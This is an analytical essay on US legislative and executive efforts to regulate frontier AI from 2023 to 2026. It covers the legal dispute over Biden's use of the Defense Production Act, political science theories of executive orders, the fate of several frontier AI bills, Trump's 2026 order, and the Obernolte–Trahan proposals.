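Republicans soon challenged the legal basis of the reports, the Defense Production Act. Mike Rounds, a member of the AI Working Group, said "There's not a national emergency" on AI (Politico, *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden’s AI order*, 2024). Cathy McMorris Rodgers, who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, found it inconsistent that Biden used the act for AI but not to speed up environmental permits for chip factories (Axios, *GOP digs in on Biden's use of defense powers for AI*, 2023). Jay Obernolte, the leader of the House task force, questioned Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo about the use of the act in June 2024. She cited other uses, such as semiconductors, in reply, according to a hostile account, the Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Rep. Obernolte Questions Secretary Raimondo on Abuse of the DPA* (2024).

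Rounds and Obernolte were both trying to pass AI legislation, so some of the objectors wanted rules.

At the March 2024 hearing, the subcommittee's chair, Nancy Mace of South Carolina, asked, "What does this have to do with defense production?" Chilson made her argument in the most detail: the act exists to deal with threats to industry's ability to supply the military, but the United States already led the world in AI, so there was no shortage to fix, and reports would not have produced more AI even if there had been. The attorneys general of 20 states made a similar complaint in a letter to Commerce.

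Rounds's point about an emergency is the weakest of these, because Section 705 does not require one. Even Mehra (2025), whose brief *Executive Orders on AI* argues that Biden exceeded the act, quotes the act's purpose as meeting defense needs "during peacetime, graduated mobilization, and national emergency".

The argument about production is harder to answer, though Commerce tried in its proposed rule. It argued that makers of aircraft, missile launchers, satellites and cybersecurity software were already using AI and would need more capable models to stay competitive. The government therefore had to know who was building such models, whether they were reliable enough for military equipment, and whether an enemy could tamper with them. It also had to prepare the defense industry for adversaries who used them to develop weapons. On this view, safety tests are relevant to production because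 the Pentagon cannot rely on a model that fails unpredictably.

This is a plausible reading of a broadly written statute, but the order's opening passages discuss fraud, bias and displaced workers, which Mehra takes as signs that Biden was pursuing something other than defense supply. The tests listed in section 4.2 are closer to national security, although the order's general definition of red-teaming also mentions discriminatory outputs.

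The Institute for Law & AI considered the main public objections "legally dubious" but found the order's use of section 705 unusual. Commerce had mostly used the section for one-time surveys of an industry, and its last such survey of AI was in 1994. The order instead required companies to report indefinitely. The January survey was therefore easier to defend legally than the quarterly reports Commerce later proposed. No court ruled on either, and the few companies affected had little reason to sue over a questionnaire.

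Other critics objected that Biden had acted while Congress was still debating. Gerald Connolly of Virginia, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, answered that this Congress had passed only 31 laws, half of them naming post offices, and that the administration had "done what Congress ought to do". Congress's slowness does not expand a president's powers under a 1950 statute, though it may excuse Biden politically.

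Some critics exaggerated the reporting duty. Mace said companies had to share their secrets "on a daily basis", but the order required "ongoing" reporting and Commerce proposed quarterly reports. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute told the subcommittee that developers had to submit to government-run red-teaming, but they only had to report their own tests. Mace's warning that a federal list of clusters and their locations would attract foreign hackers was better founded. Foreign hackers had broken into Raimondo's email the year before, and although the act makes it a crime to leak confidential reports, that does not protect them from hacking.

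Chilson also complained that the order offered "no limiting principle" for using the act. This complaint gained some support in February 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the act to make Anthropic provide its AI on the Pentagon's terms. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, thought Hegseth probably meant the act's power to compel companies to supply goods and services, which is far more coercive than the power Biden had used. But Biden's order had made it harder for a company to argue that the act does not cover AI.

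### Repeal, and what was left

The Republican platform of July 2024 called the order "dangerous" and said it imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI (quoted in MeriTalk). Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148, which also cancelled many of Biden's other actions (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*).

The instruction to collect reports ended with the order. Commerce had not finished its permanent rule, and AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) still listed it as a proposal that November. A final rule might have lasted somewhat longer, because an agency normally has to go through a public process to repeal one. But Congress can overturn recent rules by simple majority, and Republicans now controlled both chambers.

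Trump signed a replacement three days after the revocation. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes it as setting out his administration's approach of reducing regulatory burdens and promoting innovation. The replacement also required officials to review agency actions taken under Biden's order and undo any that conflicted with the new policy. Developers no longer had to report their training runs or test results to Commerce.

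The AI Safety Institute survived the order's revocation, although the bill to make it permanent had failed the month before. In June 2025 Commerce renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and it continued to work with companies by agreement. The bill that Hawley and Blumenthal introduced that September also used the order's threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

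## Does reliance on an executive order show weak support in Congress?

Neither chamber of Congress had voted on a rule for frontier developers when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, or when President Trump revoked it almost fifteen months later. Presidents issue orders for many reasons, and at least four explanations fit these facts. The obvious one is that Biden acted alone because too few members cared enough to pass a law.

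### Four explanations

The simplest explanation for relying on an executive order is that Congress never had the votes to pass a law. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, came close to saying so in June 2024, when he reported "no consensus right now" on AI rules. The political scientist Richard Neustadt had argued decades earlier that presidents fall back on their formal powers when they fail to persuade. *Power without Persuasion* (Howell 2003) quotes him calling these powers a "painful last resort".

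*With the Stroke of a Pen* (Mayer, 2001) describes a case that fits this explanation well. In January 1995 President Clinton wanted Congress to fund $40 billion in loan guarantees for Mexico, whose economy was close to collapse. The Republican leaders of both chambers backed him, but an alliance of pro-labor Democrats and isolationist Republicans refused. By 20 January these leaders had declared the bill dead. Clinton then authorized $20 billion himself, using a fund that Congress had created in 1934 to protect the dollar.

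The Mexican case shows the risk of relying on what leaders say, since their members may not follow them. An important difference from the AI case is that Clinton acted after he had made a specific request and it had failed. Biden signed his order six days after the second of the nine Insight Forums, when there was no comprehensive bill on frontier AI to count votes on.

A second explanation is that support was real, but Congress could not turn it into law. Moe and Howell (1999) argue in *Unilateral Action and Presidential Power* that passing any bill is hard because its supporters have to win at every stage in both chambers, while opponents need to win only once. Each member also answers to different voters and has hundreds of other issues to deal with. Moe and Howell therefore thought inaction was the best prediction "for most issues most of the time". Todd Young made a similar point about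 AI when he said that nobody had raised a substantive objection to the AI Safety Institute bill.

The order may also have reduced the pressure on Congress to legislate. Moe and Howell list six reasons why members might want to leave a decision to the president, and at least three apply to AI in 2023. Members may depend on the administration's expertise, the subject may change too fast for a detailed statute, or they may want to avoid a fight among themselves and "shift the responsibility" to someone else. Moe and Howell were explaining why Congress writes broad statutes, but the same motives could also make members feel less need to legislate once a president has acted.

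Finally, the order may have lost Republican votes by making a shared concern look like a Democratic program. The best evidence is a December 2024 Axios report that Ted Cruz saw the AI bills he was holding up as an extension of the Biden administration's approach to regulation.

Weak support caused the order only under the first of these explanations. If procedure blocked a law, support could still have been strong. Under the other two explanations, members stopped pressing once Biden had acted, or dropped a bill because it now looked Democratic. These members may have wanted a law, but not enough to give up much for it.

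### The inference, premise by premise

The argument from the order to a shallow coalition can be laid out in four steps:

1. Biden would have preferred a statute to an order.
2. He issued the order because he did not expect Congress to pass a statute.
3. If a deep coalition had wanted a statute, Congress would have passed one.
4. Congress did not pass one, so there was no deep coalition.

The first premise is well supported. Jon Rogowski, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, said in the Niskanen Center's *Do presidents have the power to act alone?* (2023) that presidents would rather have a comprehensive law than an order on the same subject. Acting alone may also reduce their public support. *Congressional Gridlock, Interbranch Conflict*, a study of public opinion, found that gridlock may make orders more tempting to presidents, but that the drawbacks may outweigh the benefits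 of keeping their promises this way.

The second premise is plausible but incomplete, because a president may issue an order to start a process that he hopes Congress will finish. Rogowski gave the example of President Obama, who raised the minimum wage for federal contractors. The raise covered few workers, but the administration apparently hoped it would create demand for a general increase and pressure Congress. When Biden signed his order, he likewise pressed Congress for AI legislation, though mainly on privacy and children.

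The argument depends mostly on its third premise, which is also its weakest. In the 118th Congress, a deep coalition could have included every Democratic senator and several Republicans and still lacked sixty votes. It could also have had a majority in the House without getting a vote on its bill, because Republican leaders controlled the floor.

If the third premise is true and Congress reliably passes whatever a deep coalition wants, its failure to pass an AI law would prove that support was shallow, whether or not Biden had issued an order. The order adds only a clue about what the White House expected from Congress. Biden had served in the Senate for 36 years and was well placed to judge, but if he expected no law, the reason could have been weak support, the filibuster or the House leadership.

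### What orders usually indicate about Congress

Moe and Howell use a simple model to show what a president gains by acting alone. They place every possible policy on a line and assume that each politician prefers policies closer to their own favorite point. The following version uses invented numbers, where 0 means no AI rules and 10 means the strictest rules imaginable.

Suppose policies are scored by strength, with 0 meaning no policy. The typical member of Congress wants 3, the president wants 9, and the member whose vote decides whether Congress can override a veto wants 6. If only Congress can make policy, it passes a law at 3, and the president signs it because he prefers 3 to nothing. If the president can act first, he orders 6. Most members would like to lower the policy to 3, but they cannot override his veto. He does not order 9 because the member who wants 6 would then help Congress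 override his veto and lower the policy.

In this example, a majority in Congress was ready to pass a law, but the president issued an order because he could get more of what he wanted that way. An executive order therefore does not always mean that a statute lacked the votes to pass.

But this is probably not what happened in 2023. In the model, the president can order anything Congress cannot reverse, but a real president also needs legal authority. Biden had the authority to require reports but not to require licenses or stop a release, so a statute could have given him much more than his order did. The model also omits committees, the filibuster and the time it takes to pass a bill. Moe and Howell warned that models of this kind overstate how well Congress can respond to a president.

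Howell argues more broadly in his book that orders are a source of strength, because the president moves first and acts alone. Presidents issued 10,203 executive orders between 1920 and 1998, or roughly 130 a year. Some followed defeats in Congress. In the summer of 1998, days after the Senate abandoned a major tobacco bill, Clinton restricted smoking in buildings the executive branch owned or leased. Kennedy created the Peace Corps by order after similar plans had faltered in Congress three years in a row. In KETR's *Facing Stiffened Opposition, Obama Goes It Alone*, Howell said that presidents have "a strong incentive" to act alone when they cannot advance their agenda. That incentive is the same whether too few members support the agenda or a few members block it.

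If presidents mainly used executive orders to get around a hostile Congress, they would issue more of them when the other party controls at least one chamber. Bolton and Thrower (2015), in *Legislative Capacity and Executive Unilateralism*, tested this by counting the non-ceremonial orders issued each year from 1905 to 2013. They compared years within each presidency and adjusted for factors such as war and inflation. Divided government was associated with 55 percent more orders from 1905 to 1944, but 10 percent fewer from 1945 on.

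Bolton and Thrower attribute the reversal to the growth of congressional staff and research agencies in the 1940s, which made it easier for Congress to write restrictive laws and watch what presidents did. Their result for the modern period is fairly fragile, because it was no longer statistically significant when they started the period in 1946 instead of 1945.

Counting only executive orders can also mislead, because presidents have other ways to give instructions. Kaufman and Rogowski's *Divided Government, Strategic Substitution, and Presidential Unilateralism* covers 33,921 presidential directives from 1946 to 2020, including memoranda and proclamations. Under divided government, 52 percent were executive orders or proclamations, the most visible kinds, compared with 67 percent when one party controlled the presidency and both chambers of Congress. Among important directives, the gap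 was about 4 to 7 percentage points after statistical adjustments. Presidents issued more directives overall when they faced an opposing Congress, but a larger share took forms that attract little attention.

Biden did the opposite with AI, issuing a long, heavily publicized executive order while facing a Republican House. This is mild evidence that the White House was not very worried about how Congress would react. The White House may also just have wanted the credit, since Kaufman and Rogowski found that presidents prefer visible forms of executive action on subjects the public considers important.

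In *Reexamining the Use of Unilateral Orders*, Bailey and Rottinghaus studied the legal authority that presidents cite. Of 3,493 executive orders from the mid-1930s to the mid-2000s, about nine in ten cited a statute as at least part of their authority. Presidents relied more often on statutes, and less often on their own constitutional powers, when the majority party in Congress was large and united. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act for his reporting rule, which made it an ordinary use of delegated power. But Congress delegated that power in 1950, so his citation of the act is not evidence of what members wanted in 2023.

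Researchers disagree on what drives presidents to issue orders. Howell found more orders when the majority in Congress was small and fragmented, while Bolton and Thrower found no significant effect of majority size. Rogowski described the research on divided government as "mixed findings in every possible direction". None of these studies measures how many members supported a particular policy, or how strongly. In 2023 the majorities in Congress were tiny and the House had just removed its Speaker, so on Howell's account an order was fairly likely on almost any subject Biden cared about.

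One theory challenges the idea that procedure blocked a law. Foster's *Anticipating Unilateralism* (2020) formally models bargaining between Congress and the president when members know that an order will follow if they do nothing, so blocking a bill no longer preserves existing policy. In The Journal of Politics' summary of the work, *Why doesn't Congress preempt the president's unilateral policies?*, Foster reasons that members should be at least as happy to legislate as to leave the matter to the president, and happier if they dislike the swings in policy that come with each new president. Congress acted first in 1942, when it gave Franklin Roosevelt power over farm prices because members knew he would otherwise claim it himself.

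By this logic, Republicans who disliked Biden's order should have offered a milder law to replace it. Foster argues that members often refuse to do this because voting for a compromise marks them as moderates, and primary voters or interest groups may punish them for it. This gives a mechanism for Cruz's complaint, because an order with Biden's name on it would make voting for similar legislation riskier for a Republican. Republicans also had a reason to refuse that the basic model leaves out. By the summer of 2024 their party had promised to repeal the order, so they could wait for the election.

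### An illustrative calculation

How much should the order change anyone's opinion of the coalition? The following numbers are invented, but they show how the reasoning works.

In a hypothetical set of 200 coalitions in Congress, 100 are shallow and 100 are deep but blocked. If 95 of the shallow coalitions and 80 of the deep ones end with an executive order and no statute, then 95 of the 175 coalitions with that outcome are shallow. Seeing an order and no statute therefore raises the probability that a coalition is shallow only slightly, from 50 percent to about 54 percent, because the outcome was likely either way.

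The calculation assumes that every deep coalition failed to pass a statute, which is part of the dispute. Suppose instead that Congress passes more of what deep coalitions want, so that only 50 of the 100 deep ones end with an order and no statute. Then 95 of the 145 cases with that outcome are shallow, or about 66 percent. The easier it was for a deep coalition to pass a law in 2023 and 2024, the more strongly the lack of one suggests that support was shallow.

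Other facts could change the estimate much more. Each row in the table starts from 54 percent and adds one fact, again with invented probabilities.

| Additional fact | How likely if shallow | How likely if deep but blocked | New probability of shallowness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile leaders refuse to schedule a bill | 90% | 85% | 56% |
| Sponsors of a proposal write no bill for over a year | 60% | 20% | 78% |
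| Supporters in both chambers agree on one text | 10% | 40% | 23% |

A hostile leader's refusal to schedule a bill is little evidence of weak support, because leaders can refuse however strong the support is. The other two facts are stronger evidence, because nobody could stop supporters from writing a bill or talking to their counterparts in the other chamber.

The Blumenthal–Hawley licensing framework, which led to no bill in the 118th Congress, roughly matches the second row. That counts against the group that wanted licenses, but less against supporters of other rules, since the Romney group did write a bill. Many such facts are not independent, so multiplying them together as if they were would exaggerate the evidence. For example, a proposal with no bill text is also unlikely to have a matching House version.

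### What changed after October 2023

There is little sign in the public record that legislative work on AI slowed after Biden signed the order, as it should have if the order relieved the pressure on Congress. Members introduced more AI bills in 2024 than in 2023, and the AI Working Group held seven of its nine forums after the signing. Legislators also built on the order. Cantwell and Young tried to write the AI Safety Institute into law, and the Romney group borrowed the order's compute threshold. But introducing a bill takes little effort, and the pressure could have eased where it mattered most, in the competition for floor time. Schumer gave no floor time to a frontier bill before or after the order, so there is no drop to observe.

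If the order drove Republicans away, those who had been open to new rules should have become less supportive after October 2023, and fewer should have sponsored bills. The four Republican senators most involved in the debate mostly did not follow this pattern.

| Senator | Before the order | After the order |
|---|---|---|
| Ted Cruz | Asked Congress to pause before regulating | Fought the AI Safety Institute bill and tried to rescind the order |
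| Josh Hawley | Proposed licensing with Blumenthal | Proposed compulsory testing in 2025, using the order's compute threshold |
| Mike Rounds | Helped run the forums | Disputed the order's legal basis, then cosponsored the AI Safety Institute bill |
| Todd Young | Helped run the forums | Sponsored the AI Safety Institute bill with Cantwell |

Cruz opposed new rules before Biden issued the order, so the order cannot have caused his opposition. Hawley and Young kept working with Democrats. Rounds is the most telling case, because he rejected Biden's use of the Defense Production Act but still wanted an institute that people associated with the order.

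Republicans also continued to sponsor AI bills. The AI Working Group's bill of October 2023 had two Republican sponsors. The following year, the AI Safety Institute bill had four, and two Republicans who were not among those four joined the Romney group. These numbers are small, and the institute bill was easier for Republicans to support than a licensing requirement because it put no duties on companies. But a party that regarded the whole subject as Biden's would probably not have produced even these few sponsors. No other senator supported Cruz's moratorium on rules drawn from the order.

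Most senators had stopped coming to the forums before Biden signed the executive order, so the low Republican attendance at the later forums is poor evidence that the order drove Republicans away.

The House is much harder to judge. Mike Johnson became Speaker five days before Biden signed the order, so nearly everything he said about AI as Speaker came afterwards. A change in Republican policy could reflect the order, the new Speaker, the approaching election, or increased lobbying by start-ups and investors in 2024. Johnson and Scalise mostly objected to new agencies, licenses and spending, which many Republicans would have opposed no matter who proposed them.

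The order's association with Biden probably mattered most late in 2024. By then the Republican platform had attacked the order, and Cruz could present a voluntary institute as part of a program his party had promised to end. Axios wrote that December that the mood in Congress had shifted from urgency to a "hands-off approach". The order may well have helped a few opponents stop the institute bill. It had much less to do with the failure of licensing, which House leaders rejected on other grounds. Neither bill reached the floor, so nobody can count the votes they lost because of the order.

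### The June 2026 order

President Trump issued his own order on frontier models on 2 June 2026, when his party controlled both chambers. This suggests that presidents don't turn to orders only because the other party blocks legislation.

According to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026), the order gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for identifying "covered frontier models" by their ability to carry out cyberattacks. The National Security Agency would make the final decision on which models qualified. The agencies would also create a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

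An earlier draft had reportedly allowed up to 90 days. The White House withdrew that draft on 21 May after Trump reportedly worried that it would hold American companies back against Chinese competitors. The president's own preferences therefore seem to have been the main limit on the order. An order also let the administration act quickly and keep its tests secret, and Moe and Howell list speed and secrecy among the reasons for leaving a decision to a president.

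The comparison weakens the idea that Biden relied on an order because government was divided, but it does not rule out other obstacles. Republicans still lacked sixty votes in the Senate, and some of them opposed new rules. The technology had also changed by 2026, when frontier models could find and exploit software flaws so quickly that the danger was much less hypothetical than in 2023.

JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* reported that White House officials contrasted the new order with Biden's, which they described as top-down, and said Trump worked "hand-in-hand with American industry". Still, a Republican president had accepted that the government should examine powerful models before the public could use them. This gives some support to the idea that Republicans in 2024 had objected to the policy partly because it was Biden's,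 though the new cyber risks could also have changed their minds.

Lawyers and researchers disagreed about how voluntary the arrangement was. Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in it authorizes mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) told clients that the order imposed no such requirements. Arnold & Porter noted that the order did not specify what would happen to a company that declined to take part, which left agencies room to create incentives. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) called the order "voluntary in form" but pointed to the classified tests and the review period before release. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) said that Section 3(c) had ruled out an "FDA for AI", but that the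 rest of Section 3 created much of what a compulsory system would need.

Don Beyer, the Virginia Democrat who sponsored the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, made the opposite complaint. According to JURIST, he said the order still let companies release powerful models without meaningful review, which was true judging by the order's text alone.

The text was a poor guide to what happened next. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes these events. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) also judged the framework "voluntary"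 in name only. The administration had reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it.

The critics are mostly right. A company that has seen the government pull a competitor's models has a strong reason to show officials its next model first and wait for their approval, which in practice is close to needing a license. But the government's power came from export controls, not from the June order, and this arrangement lacks most of what Blumenthal and Hawley or the Romney group wanted in a statute. Developers have no published standard to meet, and the public cannot check whether officials treat developers equally.

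The arrangement is also easy to undo. Steidler's *Beware of Today's Executive Order on AI Vanishing Without Legislation* urged Trump to seek a bipartisan law because a later president could revoke the framework or replace it with something harsher. Supporters of the AI Safety Institute made much the same argument to Congress in 2024, when Biden's order was at risk.

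## Did supporters of frontier AI rules accept costs to pass them?

What members of Congress gave up to get a law on frontier AI is better evidence of how much they wanted one than what they said in speeches. Uncommitted supporters can give the same speeches as committed ones, but they will rarely give up as much. Executive Order 14110 is poor evidence of how much Congress members wanted a law.

### What a bill is worth to its sponsor

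The political scientist David Mayhew argued in *Congress: The Electoral Connection* (1974) that the wish to win reelection explains much of what members do. One way they seek reelection is through what Mayhew called "position-taking", in which a member is "a speaker rather than a doer" and makes public statements that voters, donors or interest groups will like.

A senator who introduces a bill to test frontier models immediately pleases voters who worry about AI, and few of them ever check what happened to the bill. Passing it would take months of staff time and many favors from colleagues, and hardly anyone would credit one senator out of a hundred for the result. A senator who cares only about reelection would therefore have good reason to introduce the bill but little reason to work on passing it.

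Neither introducing a bill nor attending a famous event is enough to show how badly a senator wants a law to pass. More than 65 senators came to the first Insight Forum, but only two besides the hosts came to the one on long-term risk.

Mayhew's theory that members of Congress act to win reelection fits two of the sponsors badly. Mitt Romney announced his retirement in September 2023, seven months before he and three colleagues published their framework. Anna Eshoo announced hers a month before she and Don Beyer introduced the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act. Neither was seeking reelection, so they probably cared about the subject. But colleagues had less reason to do favors for a member who was leaving, and neither could reintroduce their proposal in the next Congress.

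### Five bills and the effort behind them

The table covers five bills from 2023 and 2024 on frontier models or the risks of generative AI. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, and Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, introduced one of them, the Secure AI Act. It would have required federal agencies to track security flaws in AI systems and keep a database of incidents that companies reported voluntarily.

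| Bill | Sponsors | Counterpart in the other chamber | Committee vote | Floor time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act (June 2023) | One Republican, one Democrat | None known | None | One request for unanimous consent, blocked |
| AI Foundation Model Transparency Act (December 2023) | Five Democrats | None known | None | None |
| Future of AI Innovation Act (April 2024) | Four Democrats, four Republicans, one independent | Yes, with different text | Approved by voice vote | None |
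| Secure AI Act (May 2024) | One Democrat, one Republican | None known | None | None |
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act (December 2024) | Two Republicans, two Democrats, one independent | None known | None | None |

Congressional committees held many hearings on AI, but apparently none devoted to any of these five bills. The bills had 23 sponsorships in all. Only Josh Hawley brought one to the floor, and he did so by requesting unanimous consent, which takes a few minutes.

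Some sponsors gave up things they wanted. Romney's group dropped its license requirement before introducing a bill. To get the AI Safety Institute bill out of committee, Maria Cantwell accepted a Ted Cruz amendment that many Democrats would have hated, though her staff implied that she hoped to change it later. The committee then took nearly five months to formally report the bill to the Senate. Committee paperwork is often slow, but because Cantwell was the chair, it is hard to blame Cruz for much of the delay.

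Warner got a small part of his Secure AI Act into law. The bill would have created an AI security center in the National Security Agency, and the defense act passed in December 2024 created one. Warner chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee and used its annual bill, which formed part of the must-pass defense act, to get the center approved. The provision placed no duties on AI developers.

### Ninety-one votes and no law

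The Kids Online Safety Act had much stronger backing than any frontier bill. Richard Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, first introduced it in February 2022. It would require social media companies to take reasonable care to prevent certain harms to minors, such as eating disorders and sexual exploitation. Civil liberties and LGBTQ groups feared that state officials would use it to suppress material they disliked. In early 2024 the sponsors narrowed what state attorneys general could enforce. About seventy senators cosponsored the bill, roughly three times the total number of sponsorships for the five frontier bills. Parents who had lost children to online harms lobbied for it in person.

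In July 2024, Majority Leader Chuck Schumer brought the bill to the Senate floor in a package with new privacy rules for children. On 25 July senators voted 86–1 to advance the package, and on 30 July they passed it 91–3. In September a House committee approved a version with different text, but Republican leaders never scheduled a floor vote. Blumenthal and Blackburn negotiated more changes that December with Elon Musk's company X, and Musk endorsed the result. Speaker Mike Johnson still had concerns about free speech, and the bill lapsed.

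This bill failed almost entirely because House leaders blocked it. Its sponsors had an agreed text in the Senate, spent floor time on it, made concessions and kept trying after a setback. Bills with committed supporters could therefore fail in the 118th Congress, so the failure of frontier AI bills does not by itself show that their supporters lacked commitment.

The frontier bills had little of the support that the children's bill had, though Blumenthal worked on both subjects. He rewrote the children's bill several times and recruited most of the Senate to back it, while on licensing he and Hawley published only a one-page document and no bill. Blumenthal evidently knew how to build a large coalition, so he either put less effort into licensing or found fewer colleagues willing to join.

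Schumer's choice is harder to interpret. He found several days for children's safety in the last week of July, so lack of time alone did not rule out a frontier AI bill. But he had no committee-approved frontier bill to bring up then, because the Senate Commerce Committee approved the AI Safety Institute bill only the day after the children's package passed. The election also shortened the autumn calendar.

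### The bill that came back in two weeks

Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, introduced the TAKE IT DOWN Act in June 2024. The bill would make it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and require platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The Senate passed it by unanimous consent in early December. The House did not vote on it, and it lapsed after Republican leaders abandoned the spending bill that contained it.

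The sponsors reintroduced the Take It Down Act in January 2025. The Senate passed it again in February, the House passed it 409–2 in April, and President Trump signed it in May. Melania Trump had campaigned for it.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act shows that House Republican leaders would accept some AI rules and were willing to put duties on large technology companies. But its supporters had to give up very little. Passing it by unanimous consent took almost no floor time, the victims were easy to identify, and several of the largest platforms supported it. To pass a frontier bill, members would have had to anger at least some companies to prevent a disaster that might never happen. The Act's success therefore does not show whether a frontier bill would have passed with a few more months.

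### Who came back in the next Congress

The 119th Congress opened on 3 January 2025, and members had to reintroduce any bill that had not passed. Reintroducing a bill takes little work because the text already exists, so a long failure to do it is stronger evidence about a sponsor's commitment than reintroduction is.

| Measure of 2023–24 | Next known version | Time after the new Congress began |
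|---|---|---|
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | Same name, January 2025 | About 2 weeks |
| Kids Online Safety Act | Same name, May 2025 | About 4 months |
| Blumenthal–Hawley licensing framework | AI Risk Evaluation Act, September 2025 | Almost 9 months |
| Future of AI Innovation Act | Same name, February 2026 | Almost 14 months |
| AI Foundation Model Transparency Act | Same subject, March 2026 | Almost 15 months |
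| Secure AI Act | Secure AI Development Act, July 2026 | Over 18 months |
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act | None known | |

Sponsors took longer to reintroduce every frontier measure than either comparison bill. Cantwell, Beyer and Warner had a good reason for part of the delay, since they were in the minority in 2025 and had little chance of moving a bill. That reason applies less to Hawley and Todd Young, whose party controlled the Senate. A new administration was also deciding what to do with the AI Safety Institute, and sponsors may have wanted to see the result before redrafting.

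Mitt Romney's retirement did the most damage to his bill. The other four senators behind it, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran, Angus King and Maggie Hassan, stayed in the Senate, but there is no sign that any of them reintroduced it. They could have done so quickly, because the text was finished and already included a threshold, an enforcer and penalties. Their apparent failure to do so is some of the better evidence that the coalition depended on Romney.

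### What 99 senators voted against

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state laws about AI. Budget rules protected the bill from a filibuster, so Senate Republicans could have enacted the ban without Democratic votes. Cruz rewrote the provision to tie it to federal broadband money. Seventeen Republican governors objected, and Blackburn, who wanted to protect children and Tennessee's musicians, negotiated a five-year version with Cruz. She then abandoned the deal and offered an amendment to remove the ban. The Senate adopted it 99–1 on 1 July, with only Tillis, who had sponsored the Secure AI Act with Warner, voting against it.

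This vote was a defeat for the companies that wanted the ban, but not all 99 senators who voted to remove it opposed it. Cruz voted to remove his own provision once it was clear that he had lost. Senators also had very different reasons for their votes. One might want her state to protect singers from AI copies of their voices, another might want a strict federal license for frontier models, and a third might think Washington should stay out of the matter. All three would vote to remove the ban, but only the second would vote for a licensing bill.

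Removing the ban also left existing law unchanged, so senators did not have to choose a regulator, a threshold or a penalty, the issues that had divided supporters of frontier rules since 2023. The vote shows that nearly all senators were unwilling to be seen stopping states from acting, but it shows almost nothing about which federal rule they would accept instead.

The AI Now Institute noted that supporters of a ban on state AI laws next threatened to put limits on those laws into the annual defense bill. Congress left the limits out. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) describes executive action as the center of that month's technology agenda. On 11 December, Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

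### The bargain Obernolte and Trahan tried

In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who had led the House task force, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, which would bring together many of the proposals of 2024. It uses the familiar threshold of 10²⁶ operations and would write the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the AI Safety Institute, into law. Its table of contents lists test facilities, public datasets, prize-style "grand challenges" and work with allies on standards, all of which were in Cantwell and Young's bill. The draft also has sections on the National AI Research Resource and on audits of temporary fellows, the subject of a Cruz amendment.

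The draft goes further than Cantwell and Young did. Licensed private auditors would check whether developers complied with the law and had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must come from help with weapons of mass destruction, from serious crimes or cyberattacks that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or from the model escaping its developer's or user's control. Precautions are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh the remaining risk. This is the kind of standard that Blumenthal and Hawley lacked in 2023, but auditors would find it very difficult to estimate either the benefits or the remaining risk.

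A frontier developer must also have had more than $50 million in revenue the previous year, counting its affiliates. Larkspur's planned model, at 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, would exceed the computing threshold. But if the company earned only $40 million, it would not count as a frontier developer, no matter how much the model helped with pathogens. The exemption addresses the complaint that rules crush start-ups, but it leaves out small companies with dangerous models.

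In exchange, states could not make or enforce laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Both sponsors took a political risk. Obernolte proposed mandatory audits two years after his party's leaders had ruled out new burdens on developers. Less than a year after the Senate had voted 99–1 against something similar, Trahan offered to suspend state laws. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A safety group told Roll Call that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

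No pair of sponsors in 2023 or 2024 had publicly offered to give up so much in exchange for rules on frontier developers. The offer is the clearest example in this history of members making a concession to get such rules.

### The bills of July and September 2026

On 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, a separate bill drawn from the larger draft (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). It would require frontier developers to publish information about risks, undergo independent safety reviews and report dangerous incidents to the government. The bill had three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. As of early September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no action after its referral to two committees. One sponsor, the Virginia Democrat Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a markup that month and new language on containing AI systems (Kelley,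 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*).

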